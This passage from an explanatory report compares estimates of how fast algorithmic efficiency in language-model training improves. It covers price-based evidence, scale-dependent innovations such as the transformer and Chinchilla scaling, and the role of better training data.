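The gap between the older and newer estimates could also reflect a real acceleration. By Ho and colleagues' capability scores, the best models improved by 0.35 units a year until around April 2024 and by 0.69 units a year afterwards.

As a rough calculation, suppose that training compute grew fivefold a year throughout, contributing 0.27 units each year. Better methods would then have contributed 0.08 units a year before the change and 0.42 after it. With k at 0.168, this implies efficiency gains of about 1.6 times a year before the change and 12 times a year after it. The exact numbers are unreliable, and the earlier one is well below other estimates for that period. But because the efficiency gain depends exponentially on b, a doubling in the pace of capability growth can imply a far larger increase in the rate of efficiency gains.

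The evidence for the speed-up itself is only moderate. The change was just short of the doubling that the team had set as its threshold. When they tested the procedure on simulated data with no acceleration, it still detected one 38% of the time on average. But a separate measure shows a similar change. METR, an organization that tests what AI systems can do, estimates the length of tasks that models can complete, based on how long the tasks take people. That length had been doubling every seven months, and in 2024 the doubling time may have fallen to four months.

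Reasoning models are the obvious explanation for much of the later progress, since every model that set a new capability record after October 2024 was one. But they may not be the full explanation, because the estimated change came several months before the first of these models.

### The overall guesses of Lifland and Ho

Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters behind the *AI 2027* scenario, reviewed the evidence in May 2025 and estimated that algorithmic efficiency grows about 6.3-fold a year. He wanted a rate for the most capable models, so he tried to exclude gains from distillation.

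Lifland started from an estimate of about fourfold a year. Comparisons at a fixed level of performance mostly gave gains of 2.5 to 3.5 times a year on text prediction and general knowledge tests, and higher gains in mathematics and coding. For example, DeepSeek-V3 appeared 21 months after GPT-4 and did better on several benchmarks with about a sixth of the training compute, which implies a gain of at least 2.8 times a year. Lifland also compared successive Qwen models trained with similar amounts of compute, and judged that their improvement was worth about a fourfold increase in compute each year.

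Lifland then raised the fourfold rate because some methods save more compute in larger training runs, and most of his comparisons would miss this. He guessed that the effect makes progress a third faster on a logarithmic scale, which gives 4^(4/3), or about 6.3. Without this highly uncertain adjustment, his estimate would be close to the conventional one.

If compute was growing 4.5-fold a year, as he estimated, a 6.3-fold efficiency gain means that better methods caused 55% of progress. Anson Ho told Lifland at the time that his own guess was about half, which would make the efficiency gain 4.5-fold a year with the same growth in compute.

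In his February 2026 article for Epoch AI, Ho's estimate had risen to 10 times a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. He says this guess might change from day to day. He is more confident that the gain is several-fold than he is in any particular figure, because different methods give that result and public comparisons between individual models also support it.

One reason to go above the published estimates is that none of them fully captures post-training. In the most relevant measurement, Ho and Arden Berg found in 2025 that early reasoning models gained roughly a factor of 10 in efficiency on tests such as GPQA and MATH, a collection of competition problems. Spread over two years, that would be about 3.2 times a year. Multiplied by a threefold yearly gain from pre-training, it would come to nearly 10. This only illustrates how the total could arise, because nobody knows whether post-training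 will keep producing gains of that size. Teaching models to reason may have been a large one-time improvement.

Ho also gives a reason to doubt his own figure. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 are almost six years apart, so tenfold progress every year would make the newer model's methods about a million times more efficient. At threefold a year, the factor would be about 700. Ho doesn't think the two designs look different enough for algorithms alone to explain a million-fold gain, so he thinks much of it must come from better data and the growing scale of training runs. The total gain would be smaller if the tenfold rate applied only to recent years, and Ho thinks progress may have sped up.

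Developers may also have inflated the measured gain by training models to do well on popular benchmarks. Ho lowers his estimate only slightly for this reason, because models also improve on tasks outside those benchmarks.

### What falling prices add

Prices are further evidence, and using them does not require guessing how much compute a company used for training. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) derived the 13-fold yearly fall in the price of a fixed benchmark score from five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill. The yearly fall was 16- to 19-fold for mathematics but only 7- to 10-fold for puzzles based on games.

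The rate also depends on how new the level of performance is. Roodman and Bye report that the price falls at a rate of 75-fold a year when a model first reaches a given score, but at only 4.7-fold a year two years later. One explanation they suggest is that a company can charge extra while it is the only one offering that performance, and the price drops quickly when competitors arrive, even if nobody has found a more efficient method. An average over these stages therefore includes shrinking profit margins as well as technical progress.

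Gundlach and colleagues tried to remove that effect. For each model, they multiplied the number of tokens it used on a benchmark by the lowest price that any provider charged. A reasoning model that needs many more tokens therefore counts as more expensive, even if each token is cheap. They then fitted the formula

log(price) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × t

Here t is the date, and the logit, ln(score / (1 − score)), stretches out differences near 0% and 100%. The coefficient β₂ measures how fast the price changes at a fixed score. The main analysis includes only models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score.

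| Benchmark | Yearly price fall, all models | Open-weight models only | Open-weight models, after removing cheaper chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 5.3× | 4.6× | 3.2× |
| OTIS Mock AIME (competition mathematics) | 11.7× | 4.7× | 3.3× |

For mathematics, most of the reduction comes from looking only at open-weight models. The last step divides by 1.43, which assumes that the cost of a given amount of computing falls 30% a year. Dividing instead by 1.49, Epoch AI's newer estimate of the factor by which chips improve each year, would give 3.1 for both benchmarks, so the result does not depend much on that choice.

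The estimate depends more on which models Gundlach and colleagues include. Across all open-weight models on GPQA Diamond, not just the best value at each date, the price fell by a factor of only 1.2 a year, less than cheaper chips alone would produce. They think this is because many developers aim for qualities other than low price, such as speed. Using only open-weight models to remove the effect of profit margins also assumes that open and closed models make technical progress at the same rate. If closed models progressed faster, the restriction would remove some of that progress too.

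The remaining factor of 3 applies to the cost of running models, and the corresponding gain in training could be very different. Under the 2022 scaling law, a developer with more compute should increase parameters and training text in roughly equal proportion. Training compute is proportional to their product, so it grows with the square of model size, while the cost of producing each token grows only in proportion to size. If every developer followed this rule, a model that cost a third as much to run would take a ninth of the compute to train, and the price evidence would favor the tenfold view.

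The same conversion turns a 13-fold price fall into a 169-fold training gain, which is hard to believe. Lifland applied it to an earlier estimate that prices were falling 40-fold a year, got a 1,600-fold gain, and dismissed the result as obviously too large. The rule fails when developers train smaller models on more text. A model with a third of the parameters and three times the text takes the same compute to train but costs a third as much per token to run. A threefold fall in running costs could therefore reflect either a ninefold gain in training efficiency or no gain at all.

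Gundlach and colleagues' data are a more direct problem for the high estimates. The cost of running the best model on a benchmark has been rising by 3 to 18 times a year, because the leading models are larger and write longer answers. Some of the improvement in scores therefore comes from spending more at inference. Among the best-value models on GPQA Diamond, scores improved only about half as fast after the team controlled for the cost of running the benchmark. The effect was much smaller for mathematics. Neither Scher's analysis nor the Rosetta Stone estimates adjust for this cost, so both may attribute some gains from longer answers to training methods.

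Scher considers the price evidence a small reason to lower his range, since the studies that count tokens find slower progress than he does. But prices cannot distinguish a threefold yearly gain from a tenfold one without better information about how developers divide their compute between training and use.

### Whether fast catch-up applies to the leading models

The main objection to using the highest figures in forecasts is that matching a score is easier than reaching it first. Followers can benefit from distillation and from knowing that the target is reachable. They can also look efficient simply because the first model to reach the score used far more compute than it needed. In Scher's data, Grok 3 was the first model to score 45, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched it about a week later with an estimated tenth of the compute, a gap too large to be the result of one week's algorithmic progress.

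Scher accepts that his figures measure only catch-up progress, but argues that this is useful to measure in its own right. Someone who wants to know how soon many more developers could build a model with a dangerous ability does not need to know whether the savings come from new algorithms, distillation or a wasteful first attempt. For that purpose, he sees no principled reason to exclude distilled models, because developers will normally use existing models to help train new ones. He allows for exceptions, since a company can restrict access to its best models.

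He also reran the analysis without Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, which critics consider unusually compute-heavy. The weighted mean fell from 57-fold to 44-fold a year, and the median stayed at 16-fold. Those two models therefore do not fully explain the fast rate, though newer models could still look better than they are because their developers trained them with the benchmarks in mind.

The estimates near sixfold a year are more relevant to the leading developers. Lifland estimated frontier progress directly, and the main Rosetta Stone calculation follows the most capable models and is meant to exclude distilled ones. Ho's tenfold guess is higher mainly because of post-training, where public data are scarcest.

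Catch-up and frontier rates lead to very different forecasts. Suppose a company trains the world's best model with 10^26 FLOP. If catch-up progress runs at 20 times a year, a competitor could match that model a year later with 5 × 10^24 FLOP. If frontier progress runs at 6 times a year, the leader could then use another 10^26 FLOP to train a model that would have taken 6 × 10^26 FLOP with the old methods. Applying the catch-up rate to the leader would overstate that figure as 20 × 10^26.

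## The case that measured gains depend on larger training runs

Most estimates treat an efficiency gain as one factor that applies to training runs of any size, but some innovations are scale-dependent: they save little compute in small runs and a great deal in large ones. If a few such methods account for most of the measured gain, then the gain comes largely from growing training budgets, which make the same methods save more compute each year, rather than from a steady flow of new ideas. It would slow down if budgets stopped growing. Epoch AI now gives this as one reason existing estimates may not have measured what people thought they did.

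### How a steeper curve makes the gain grow

Suppose that an old method and a new one both follow simple scaling laws in training compute C:

old method: L = E + A/C^a

new method: L = E + B/C^b

L and E are again the loss and the part of it that scaling cannot remove. Here the exponents a and b determine how steeply the loss falls as compute grows. To find the efficiency gain for a run of size C with the new method, set the two losses equal, solve for the compute the old method would need, and divide by C:

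gain = (A/B)^(1/a) × C^(b/a − 1)

If the exponents a and b are equal, C drops out and the gain is the same at every scale. If b is larger than a, the gain grows with compute.

For example, if a is 0.06, b is 0.09, and the two curves cross at 10^14 FLOP, then b/a − 1 is 0.5 and the gain is the square root of C/10^14.

| Compute used with the new method | Compute the old method would need | Efficiency gain |
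|---|---|---|
| 10^14 FLOP | 10^14 FLOP | 1× |
| 10^16 FLOP | 10^17 FLOP | 10× |
| 10^18 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP | 100× |
| 10^22 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10,000× |

Both methods stay the same from the first row to the last. If a developer's compute budget grew fourfold a year, the gain over the old method would double every year, and a chart of the results by date would look like steady algorithmic progress. A researcher who tested the new method at 10^12 FLOP would reject it, because at that scale it needs ten times as much compute as the old one.

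### What small experiments can account for

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach, Alex Fogelson and colleagues at MIT try to identify the inventions behind the 22,000-fold total. (Gundlach also led the study of falling prices.) The team began with ablations, in which they swapped one component of a model for an older version and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss. The model was a transformer with 3.6 million parameters, trained on 20 tokens of text per parameter. Training it took about 1.6 × 10^15 FLOP.

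| Component | What it does | Change tested | Efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation function | Transforms the output of each artificial neuron | GeLU to SwiGLU | 1.17× |
| Position encoding | Tells the model the order of the tokens | Sinusoidal to rotary | 1.44× |
| Learning-rate schedule | Sets how large the updates are at each stage of training | Three schedules compared | Under 1.05× |
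| Normalization | Keeps the model's internal values in a steady range | After each block to before it | 1.87× |
| Optimizer | Turns errors into changes to the parameters | SGD to AdamW | 1.87× |

These gains are small, and they do not multiply. The team built a "retro" transformer that resembles the 2017 original by reversing changes to the activation function, position encoding, schedule and normalization all at once. If the separate gains multiplied, the modern version would be 3.43 times as efficient as the retro one, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient. The team compares this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it may do worse than it did in the original Model T. Swapping parts one at a time therefore exaggerates what each contributed.

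This is a problem for any estimate that combines published improvements, including Amodei's account of progress as many small multipliers. The MIT team also found that papers proposing a new method usually report larger gains from it than later papers that use it as a baseline.

The biggest single step at this scale was the move from LSTMs to transformers. LSTMs, or long short-term memory networks, are the main type of recurrent network that transformers replaced. The modern transformer, including the refinements above, was 6.28 times as efficient as an LSTM.

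The team then included rough estimates from other research for changes they could not easily test: a 2-fold gain from mixture of experts (a design that uses only part of the network for each token), 3-fold from better datasets and 1.6-fold from better ways of dividing text into tokens. Combined with the changes they did test, these account for a gain of about 60-fold, which leaves a factor of more than 350 unexplained.

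### A gap that widens with scale

To look for the missing gain, the MIT team trained LSTMs with 1.6 to 11.2 million parameters and transformers with 1.6 to 29 million. They used the same web text for both and put equal effort into tuning the learning rates. They also switched off dropout, which older LSTMs needed because their datasets were small. In one test this improved the LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9, so the LSTM was not a deliberately weak baseline.

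The transformer's advantage grew quickly as the loss fell. It was 6.28 times as efficient at a loss of 5.3, which takes a transformer about 10^15 FLOP, and 26 times as efficient at a loss of 4.4. By contrast, the curves for the retro and modern transformers were nearly parallel, as were those for the two optimizers. The steeper slope therefore came with the transformer itself, and the later refinements the team tested barely changed it.

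Other research is divided on whether a network's design can change the slope. The paper cites a study of speech models that also found a steeper curve for transformers than for LSTMs, and a study of translation models in which several designs, including a transformer-LSTM hybrid, improved with extra data at about the same rate.

### Two changes and 91% of the gain

The other scale-dependent change in the MIT analysis is the rebalancing of model size and training text. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues published a scaling law under which most of any extra compute should go to larger models. An equal split between the two replaced this advice in 2022. Researchers call it Chinchilla scaling, after the model that Hoffmann's team trained to demonstrate it.

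*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* calculates the value of the change, without running an experiment, by assuming that the 2022 law is correct and working out how much compute a developer wastes by following the 2020 advice. The waste shrinks at first as runs get larger, then grows. It is a factor of 3.7 at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the team's estimate of the frontier budget for 2023, and nearly 10 at 2 × 10^23 FLOP, their estimate for 2025. The 2023 factor agrees with Ho and colleagues' estimate of 2 to 4 for the same change.

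Extending all the curves to the 2025 budget gives a total gain of 21,400 times over an LSTM. The move from LSTMs to transformers trained on the 2020 advice contributes a factor of 846, and the Chinchilla rebalancing contributes one of nearly 10. Together, these two changes account for 91% of the gain on a logarithmic scale.

For 2023, the same method gives a 725-fold gain from the transformer, 3.7-fold from the rebalancing and 2.6-fold from everything that does not depend on scale. Multiplied together, these gains come to about 6,930-fold, roughly a third of the 22,000-fold total. The team suggests that better data, better tokenizers and many small innovations could account for the rest.

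A 6,930-fold gain over the 11 years from 2012 to 2023 averages 2.23 times a year. The team contrasts this with 2.83 times a year, the equivalent of Ho and colleagues' eight-month halving time. Part of the difference comes from the choice of dates, since a 22,000-fold gain over the same 11 years would be only 2.5 times a year. The two studies' estimates of the historical rate are therefore close, but their explanations of its cause differ.

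The abstract for the ICML 2026 conference repeats the 6,930-fold total and says that close to 90% of the logarithmic gain came from scale-dependent innovations. The paper's latest revision has a lower total but almost the same shares:

| Result | First version | Latest revision |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer's advantage near 10^15 FLOP | 6.28× | 7.9× |
| Advantage at a lower loss | 26× | 29× |
| Extrapolated advantage at 2017 budgets | 91× | 77× |
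| Total gain by 2023 | 6,930× | 3,360× |
| Share due to the two scale-dependent changes | 89% | 88% |
| Yearly factor, 2012 to 2023 | 2.23× | 2.1× |

If these results are right, a yearly rate of progress has no meaning until someone specifies the older method used for comparison. The team illustrates this with a series of modern mixture-of-experts transformers that differ only in their compute budgets, which grow 4.2-fold a year. Their efficiency gain over LSTMs rises 63% a year without any new discoveries, while their gain over ordinary transformers stays at 2 times because the team treats the benefit of mixture of experts as constant.

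The benefits also go mainly to the richest developers. A company training at the frontier can train thousands of times more efficiently than it could with an LSTM, while a small laboratory gains far less from the same published methods.

### How far the extrapolation can be trusted

The experiments are far smaller than the runs they are meant to explain. The largest transformer had 29 million parameters and was trained on 40 tokens per parameter, which took about 2 × 10^17 FLOP. The 2023 budget is about 65,000 times larger. The LSTM results require an even longer extrapolation. If transformers are several hundred times as efficient at 10^22 FLOP, an LSTM would need more than 10^24 FLOP to match them, and the largest LSTM in the experiments had only 11.2 million parameters.

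Small errors in the exponents produce very large errors in the estimated gain over such wide ranges of compute. In the numerical example above, the gain rises by a factor of 316 when compute increases by five orders of magnitude. If the old method's exponent were 0.07 instead of 0.06, the gain would rise by a factor of only 27. The latest revision of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* includes sensitivity checks with results ranging from 485 times to 35,860 times.

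The LSTM's exponent is less certain than the transformer's, because researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers well and published very little on how to scale LSTMs. The MIT team acknowledges that better settings might narrow the gap or change the slope. Researchers long considered the SGD optimizer much worse than Adam for training transformers, for example, until a 2025 study found that small batches and high momentum nearly closed that gap.

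Another objection is that the team tested too few methods. An online reply, *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, counts six innovations in the ablations and more than 40 in the field. It lists techniques from DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 that the MIT team did not test. Many are too recent to explain progress up to 2023, but they matter for the current rate. If the transformer's true slope is shallower than the fit suggests, untested methods must have contributed more to the historical total too.

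The analysis also leaves out post-training, and the team treats the gain from reasoning models as outside the period it studied. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, published by Forethought, a research organization that studies the effects of advanced AI, argues that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards is probably scale-dependent too, since a model must solve some problems before it can learn from its successes. But no study has yet measured how the gain from such training changes with compute.

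The MIT team may understate how much the benefit of mixture of experts depends on scale. Most of the comparisons they reviewed put the benefit at about 2 times or less, so they used a constant 2. Forethought cites two scaling studies that found much larger benefits, 7 times at 10^22 FLOP in one and 20 times at 10^20 FLOP in the other, and in both the benefit grows with compute. The two studies' estimates differ, but using either would raise the estimated share of progress that depends on scale.

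### Progress with a fixed budget

Forethought uses the first version's results to estimate how fast efficiency would have improved if training runs had never grown beyond 10^18 FLOP. With that cap, the gain between 2017 and 2025 falls from 21,400 times to 155 times. The doubling time lengthens from about 7 months to about 13, so the yearly gain falls from a factor of 3.5 to 1.9.

The MIT paper gives a much lower figure in its discussion, 20-fold progress at 10^18 FLOP. Forethought's number fits the experiments better, since they already show a 26-fold advantage over LSTMs in smaller runs.

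Even the slower rate of 1.9 times a year comes almost entirely from the arrival of the transformer. The innovations that the MIT team treats as independent of scale raised efficiency 2.6 times over eight years, or about 13% a year, which is slower than the improvement in chips. This figure excludes better data and post-training, so it underestimates total progress with a fixed budget. Still, it shows that little of the measured gain came from the steady refinement that a single yearly factor suggests.

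There is little evidence on whether recent methods continue to steepen the curve. If they do, extra compute should improve newer model families more than older ones. Ho and colleagues' estimates for Meta's three Llama families do not show this trend, since the newest family has the lowest slope. But the estimates are rough, and none of the models uses mixture of experts, the recent change with the best evidence of scale dependence.

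The difference matters for proposals to limit AI development. One draft international agreement would cap training runs at 10^24 FLOP. Its designers assume that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, so the agreement would also restrict research on algorithms. Forethought argues that if most gains require larger runs, the cap would work better than the designers expect and the restrictions on research would be less necessary.

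Conversely, a plan to hold back new algorithms while letting training runs grow would probably fail, because scale makes good methods easier to notice. Forethought imagines a world that reached 2026 without discovering the transformer. In that world, even a badly built transformer might beat an LSTM by a factor of 100, and someone would soon try it.

### The Chicago study and the scale of discovery

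In *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), Sanderson, Foley and colleagues at the University of Chicago reached a similar conclusion from published results and a few small experiments. They divide innovations into compute-independent ones, which help about equally at every scale, and compute-dependent ones, which help mainly in large runs.

| Innovation | Estimated efficiency gain | Classification |
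|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 20–50× | Compute-dependent |
| Mixture of experts | 7–11× | Compute-dependent |
| Sparse attention | 4.8–7× | Compute-dependent |
| Multi-query attention | 1× | Compute-dependent |
| Rotary position encoding | 1.7× | Compute-independent |
| Layer normalization | 1.67× | Compute-independent |
| FlashAttention | 1× | Compute-independent |

Attention is the operation by which a transformer relates each token to the others. Sparse attention skips some of those comparisons, and multi-query attention saves memory when the finished model runs. FlashAttention makes training 2 to 4 times faster on the same chips but leaves the number of operations unchanged, so its measured efficiency gain is 1x, meaning no improvement.

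The 2017 translation experiments that introduced the transformer provide a check on the MIT extrapolation because they were real runs of intermediate size. The smaller transformer used 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP and did at least as well as an older system that used 7.7 × 10^19, a gain of 23 times. The larger one used 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP and roughly matched a system that used 1.2 × 10^21, a gain of 52 times. The MIT team's extrapolation for that year is 91 times, or 77 in the latest revision, but translation is a different task, so the figures need not match exactly. The gains of 23 and 52 times lie between the 6 that the MIT team measured in tiny runs and the hundreds they project for large ones, which is consistent with the advantage growing with scale.

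The evidence on mixture of experts is weaker. The figure of 11 comes from comparing the chip-hours used to train DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B, but these models differ in many ways besides mixture of experts, including the chips they were trained on.

Sanderson and colleagues also trained small versions of GPT-2 with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. Sparse attention and multi-query attention reduced the smaller model's efficiency to 0.52 and 0.67 times the baseline, respectively. In the larger model, efficiency stayed close to the baseline, at 0.96 and 0.93 times. The team would expect this pattern from compute-dependent methods.

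But the gains from the supposedly compute-independent methods also changed with scale. Layer normalization, rotary encoding and FlashAttention together gave a gain of 3.5 times in the smaller model and only 1.8 times in the larger one. The reported results are also inconsistent, because sparse attention ended with a lower loss than the baseline in the larger model (3.418 against 3.542), which should give a gain above 1 by the study's own definition. Because the experiments cover only two model sizes and contain this discrepancy, they add little to the evidence from published results.

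Henry Josephson, a member of the Chicago team, drew a stronger conclusion in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025). Josephson estimates that compute-dependent innovations account for perhaps 99% of the cumulative gain, and argues that researchers needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate them.

The history of these methods contradicts the second part of that claim. Researchers found the transformer, mixture of experts and multi-query attention in runs that were very small by today's standards. The larger of the two original transformers took about a twenty-millionth of the compute later used for Grok 4. The Chicago paper acknowledges that researchers may first identify a compute-dependent method in a small experiment, and it defines such methods by where their largest benefits appear.

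A method that is most valuable at large scale can therefore still take little compute to discover, provided researchers can predict its benefits. If the gain grows along a regular curve, they can train several small models, measure the slope and extrapolate. The MIT experiments did this for the transformer with models of under 30 million parameters. The transformer was also an easy case, since a sixfold gain at the smallest scale is easy to detect. A method that starts out slightly worse than the old one would be much harder to recognize.

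Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, made a related objection, arguing that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments and that algorithmic progress has not slowed even though the world can afford fewer runs at full frontier scale. Josephson replied that even a minor experiment at a leading company may now use dozens or hundreds of H100 chips. Experiments that large may reveal scale-dependent gains, which would give companies with the most compute an advantage in finding new methods as well as in using them.

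### Measuring progress every few months

How much this problem affects a yearly estimate depends on the period the comparison covers. The 22,000-fold total spans about a decade of rapidly growing budgets. An AI company can instead compare each new set of methods with the one it used a few months earlier. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, uses invented numbers to illustrate how much scale matters over such a short period.

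In the example, a company trains its best model of 2025 with 10^25 FLOP. In 2026 it trains a better one with new methods and 3 × 10^25 FLOP. According to the scaling curve for its 2025 methods, they would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the new model. Dividing 10^26 by 3 × 10^25 gives an efficiency gain of about 3.3 times.

The company could also measure the gain at the old budget. It would train a smaller model with the 2026 methods and 10^25 FLOP, then estimate how much compute it would take to match that model with the 2025 methods. If the answer is 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, the gain is 2.5 times. Both calculations compare the same methods, but the first result is higher because it includes the extra benefit that the new methods get from a threefold larger run.

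The higher figure is right for a company whose budget is growing, but the lower one is better for predicting progress with constant compute, the case that matters in debates about whether AI research could accelerate itself.

More frequent measurement brings the two results closer together because compute has less time to grow between measurements. If compute triples over the year, it grows only about 1.3-fold each quarter. If the company measures every quarter, compares each set of methods with the previous one, and the curve steepens by equal steps, the two results differ by less than 2% each quarter and by about 7% over the year, compared with 33% when the company measures only once.

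Long comparisons have the opposite effect. If the gain in the example kept growing with compute at the same rate, the 2026 methods would appear about 15 times as efficient as the 2025 methods after a thousandfold increase in compute.

Davidson guesses that AI companies measure their progress every few months, and that rumors of internal gains of "10x/year" come from comparisons at the newer model's budget. If so, scale dependence would inflate those figures far less than it inflates a total measured against LSTMs. But frequent measurement cannot establish whether researchers would have found the same methods, or found them worth using, if budgets had stayed small. Davidson wants AI companies to publish the gain at both the old and the new budget, so that real numbers can replace the invented ones.

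## The case that better data explains much of the gain

Anson Ho of Epoch AI guesses that algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year, which implies a million-fold gain between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. He doubts that new algorithms alone could produce a gain that large. DeepSeek-V3 has a mixture of experts and newer kinds of attention and position encoding, but it is still a transformer that learns to predict text. Ho thinks better training data explains a large part of the gain. In most estimates, any gain that compute cannot explain counts as algorithmic progress, including savings from switching to better text.

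### From web pages to targeted training data

Ho credits the AI researcher Beren Millidge with the best argument for this view, made in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025). Millidge argues mainly from experience in the field and offers little systematic evidence. His central example is Alibaba's Qwen3, which has nearly the same architecture and training setup as Meta's older Llama 2 but performs far better. Millidge thinks Llama 2 would need many orders of magnitude more compute to match Qwen3, even with unlimited data of the kind it was trained on.

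Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages. Qwen3's larger dataset includes a great deal of synthetic data (text generated by other models), with mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions that resemble the benchmarks. Millidge compares the result to the Flynn effect, the rise in human IQ scores during the twentieth century. Llama 2 could probably answer more questions about obscure web content such as old forum posts, but benchmarks don't include such questions.

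Developers also filter out poor text and adjust the mixture of sources. Millidge cites Microsoft's Phi models, small models trained largely on synthetic text, as an example of how much performance can improve with model size and compute held fixed.

Large AI developers spend heavily on data. Millidge puts the yearly revenue of two data suppliers, Scale AI and Surge AI, at around $1 billion each, most of it from these developers. The money pays doctors, PhDs and other experts to write questions and worked answers, and it funds practice environments such as close copies of the Amazon or Airbnb websites. This spending is good evidence that developers expect data to improve their models, but it doesn't show how much training compute the data saves.

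Millidge still credits algorithms with some of the gain. He regards reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards as a real algorithmic advance, although it also depends on good datasets, and he sees signs that new architectures and optimizers have begun to matter more. He suggests settling the question by training models with an old and a new recipe, each on both old and new data, using the same compute each time.

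### Changing the recipe and the data separately

Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, ran an experiment close to the one Millidge proposed. They chose one published model recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained models from scratch on combinations of the two, with up to 10^19 FLOP. The recipes ranged from GPT-2's to that of OLMo 2, an open model. The oldest dataset, OpenWebText, has about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The newest, UltraFineWeb, is far larger and more carefully filtered.

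Patel and Han scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple choice. At 10^19 FLOP, the improvement in data over the whole period was equivalent to multiplying compute by 12.0, or by 1.51 each year. The improvement in recipes was equivalent to multiplying it by 3.7, or by 1.24 each year.

These gains overlap. Multiplied together they would come to 44-fold, but changing both the data and the recipe gave only 1.57 times a year, or about 15-fold over six years. The 12.0 and 3.7 therefore show roughly which change mattered more, but they can't be used to split the total exactly between the two changes.

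The models were also tiny. Training Grok 4 took about 50 million times as much compute as the largest of these runs. Patel and Han suspect that filtering helps small models most, because a large model has room to learn from mediocre text too. Strict filtering can also leave so little text that a large model has to train on it many times. And many changes to model design were valuable because they stopped very large runs from failing or running out of memory, a benefit that doesn't show up in small runs.

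However, the experiment leaves out synthetic data and paid expert work, which are central to Millidge's argument. It also shows how much the judgment of which data is better depends on the test. Models trained on the Pile, a varied collection that includes scientific papers, computer code and patents, scored much worse than those trained on the older OpenWebText. Patel and Han think this is because the benchmarks consist of questions in ordinary English, and much of the Pile does little to prepare a model for them.

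Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026) gives data quality a smaller role. He studied the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a model about the size of the smallest GPT-2 to a fixed loss as quickly as possible. Contestants all use the same data, so their records mainly reflect better algorithms. Gundlach estimates a gain of 1.61 times a year between 2019 and 2026, about 30-fold overall, though he warns that some of the winning techniques work only at this scale.

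To estimate the effect of data, he used Andrej Karpathy's replications of GPT-2. Karpathy matched the largest GPT-2 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to short passages, using fewer than 30 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, a filtered collection of educational web pages. The original model had processed about 100 billion tokens. To match the smallest GPT-2, Karpathy needed about a tenth as many tokens as the original.

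However, OpenAI had trained GPT-2 on the same text many times, while Karpathy used fresh text and a better balance between model size and data. Gundlach guesses that higher data quality alone, with the amount of data held fixed, saved a factor of only 2 to 4. He concludes that "it is not the data, but how you use it". Counting every change in data and its use raises his total from about 30-fold to 300-fold, or around 2.2-fold a year.

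By this broader count, data accounts for about 40% of Gundlach's total on a logarithmic scale, and the same share calculated from Patel and Han's separate gains is about two-thirds. The two analyses disagree more about whether to credit the text itself or the way developers use it than about data's overall share. Gundlach also finds the data explanation more convincing for specialized benchmarks such as FrontierMath, for which ordinary web text contains little relevant material.

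### An estimate of the purely algorithmic part

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, tried to estimate how much of the progress is left after excluding data and other influences. His essay *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* sorts improvements into five categories. Byrnes says he has no experience training language models and wrote the essay partly to invite corrections.

| Category | Examples | Byrnes's assessment |
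|---|---|---|
| Core learning algorithm | Transformer, mixture of experts, optimizers | Transformer very important; later changes under 10× since 2018 |
| Longer inputs | Attention methods that need less memory | Probably very important, size unknown |
| Tuning for particular hardware | FlashAttention, lower-precision arithmetic | Perhaps 20× over a crude first version, with a ceiling |
| Data | Expert answers, distillation, filtering | Improves the best models, size unknown |
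| New kinds of training and use | Reinforcement learning, images, tools | Important, but not measurable as efficiency |

The figure of under 10 excludes Chinchilla scaling as well as the transformer. Byrnes allows a factor of 3 for mixture of experts, less than 1.5 for the smaller components tested in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, and 2 for methods the study left out. These multiply to about 9, or roughly 30% a year since 2018.

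Byrnes checked his account against nanochat, a small model by Karpathy that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training it costs $73, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 seven years earlier, a 600-fold reduction. Byrnes suggests factors of 6 for cheaper hardware, 5 for learning algorithms, 2.5 for hardware-specific tuning and 8 for better data. He chose these numbers to be plausible and to multiply to 600, so they are not evidence for his account. But dividing the total by his hardware factor leaves a 100-fold reduction, or a factor of 1.9 a year, well short of a tenfold yearly gain.

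Byrnes also doubts Amodei's estimate of fourfold a year, because seven years at that rate would multiply efficiency by 16,000. He suspects that some of the gains Amodei counts are improvements in hardware. A commenter pointed out that Amodei gave fourfold as the current rate, not the rate for all seven years. Another commenter had always assumed that such figures included better data. If they do, a fourfold rate would be compatible with slow progress in algorithms alone.

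Other commenters objected to the categories. One argued that reinforcement learning does count as an efficiency gain, since a small model trained this way can match a larger one that isn't. This is correct under the usual definition of effective compute, so Byrnes's estimate of 30% a year covers only one part of algorithmic progress.

The same commenter would count synthetic data as algorithmic too, because better algorithms produce it. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, generated its own training data by playing against itself, which was clearly an algorithmic advance. Similarly, a collection of mathematics problems with checkable answers is of little use for reinforcement learning until someone makes that training work. When a method and its data depend on each other this closely, no experiment can assign each a unique share of the gain. Patel and Han could vary method and data separately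 because any of their recipes can use any collection of web text.

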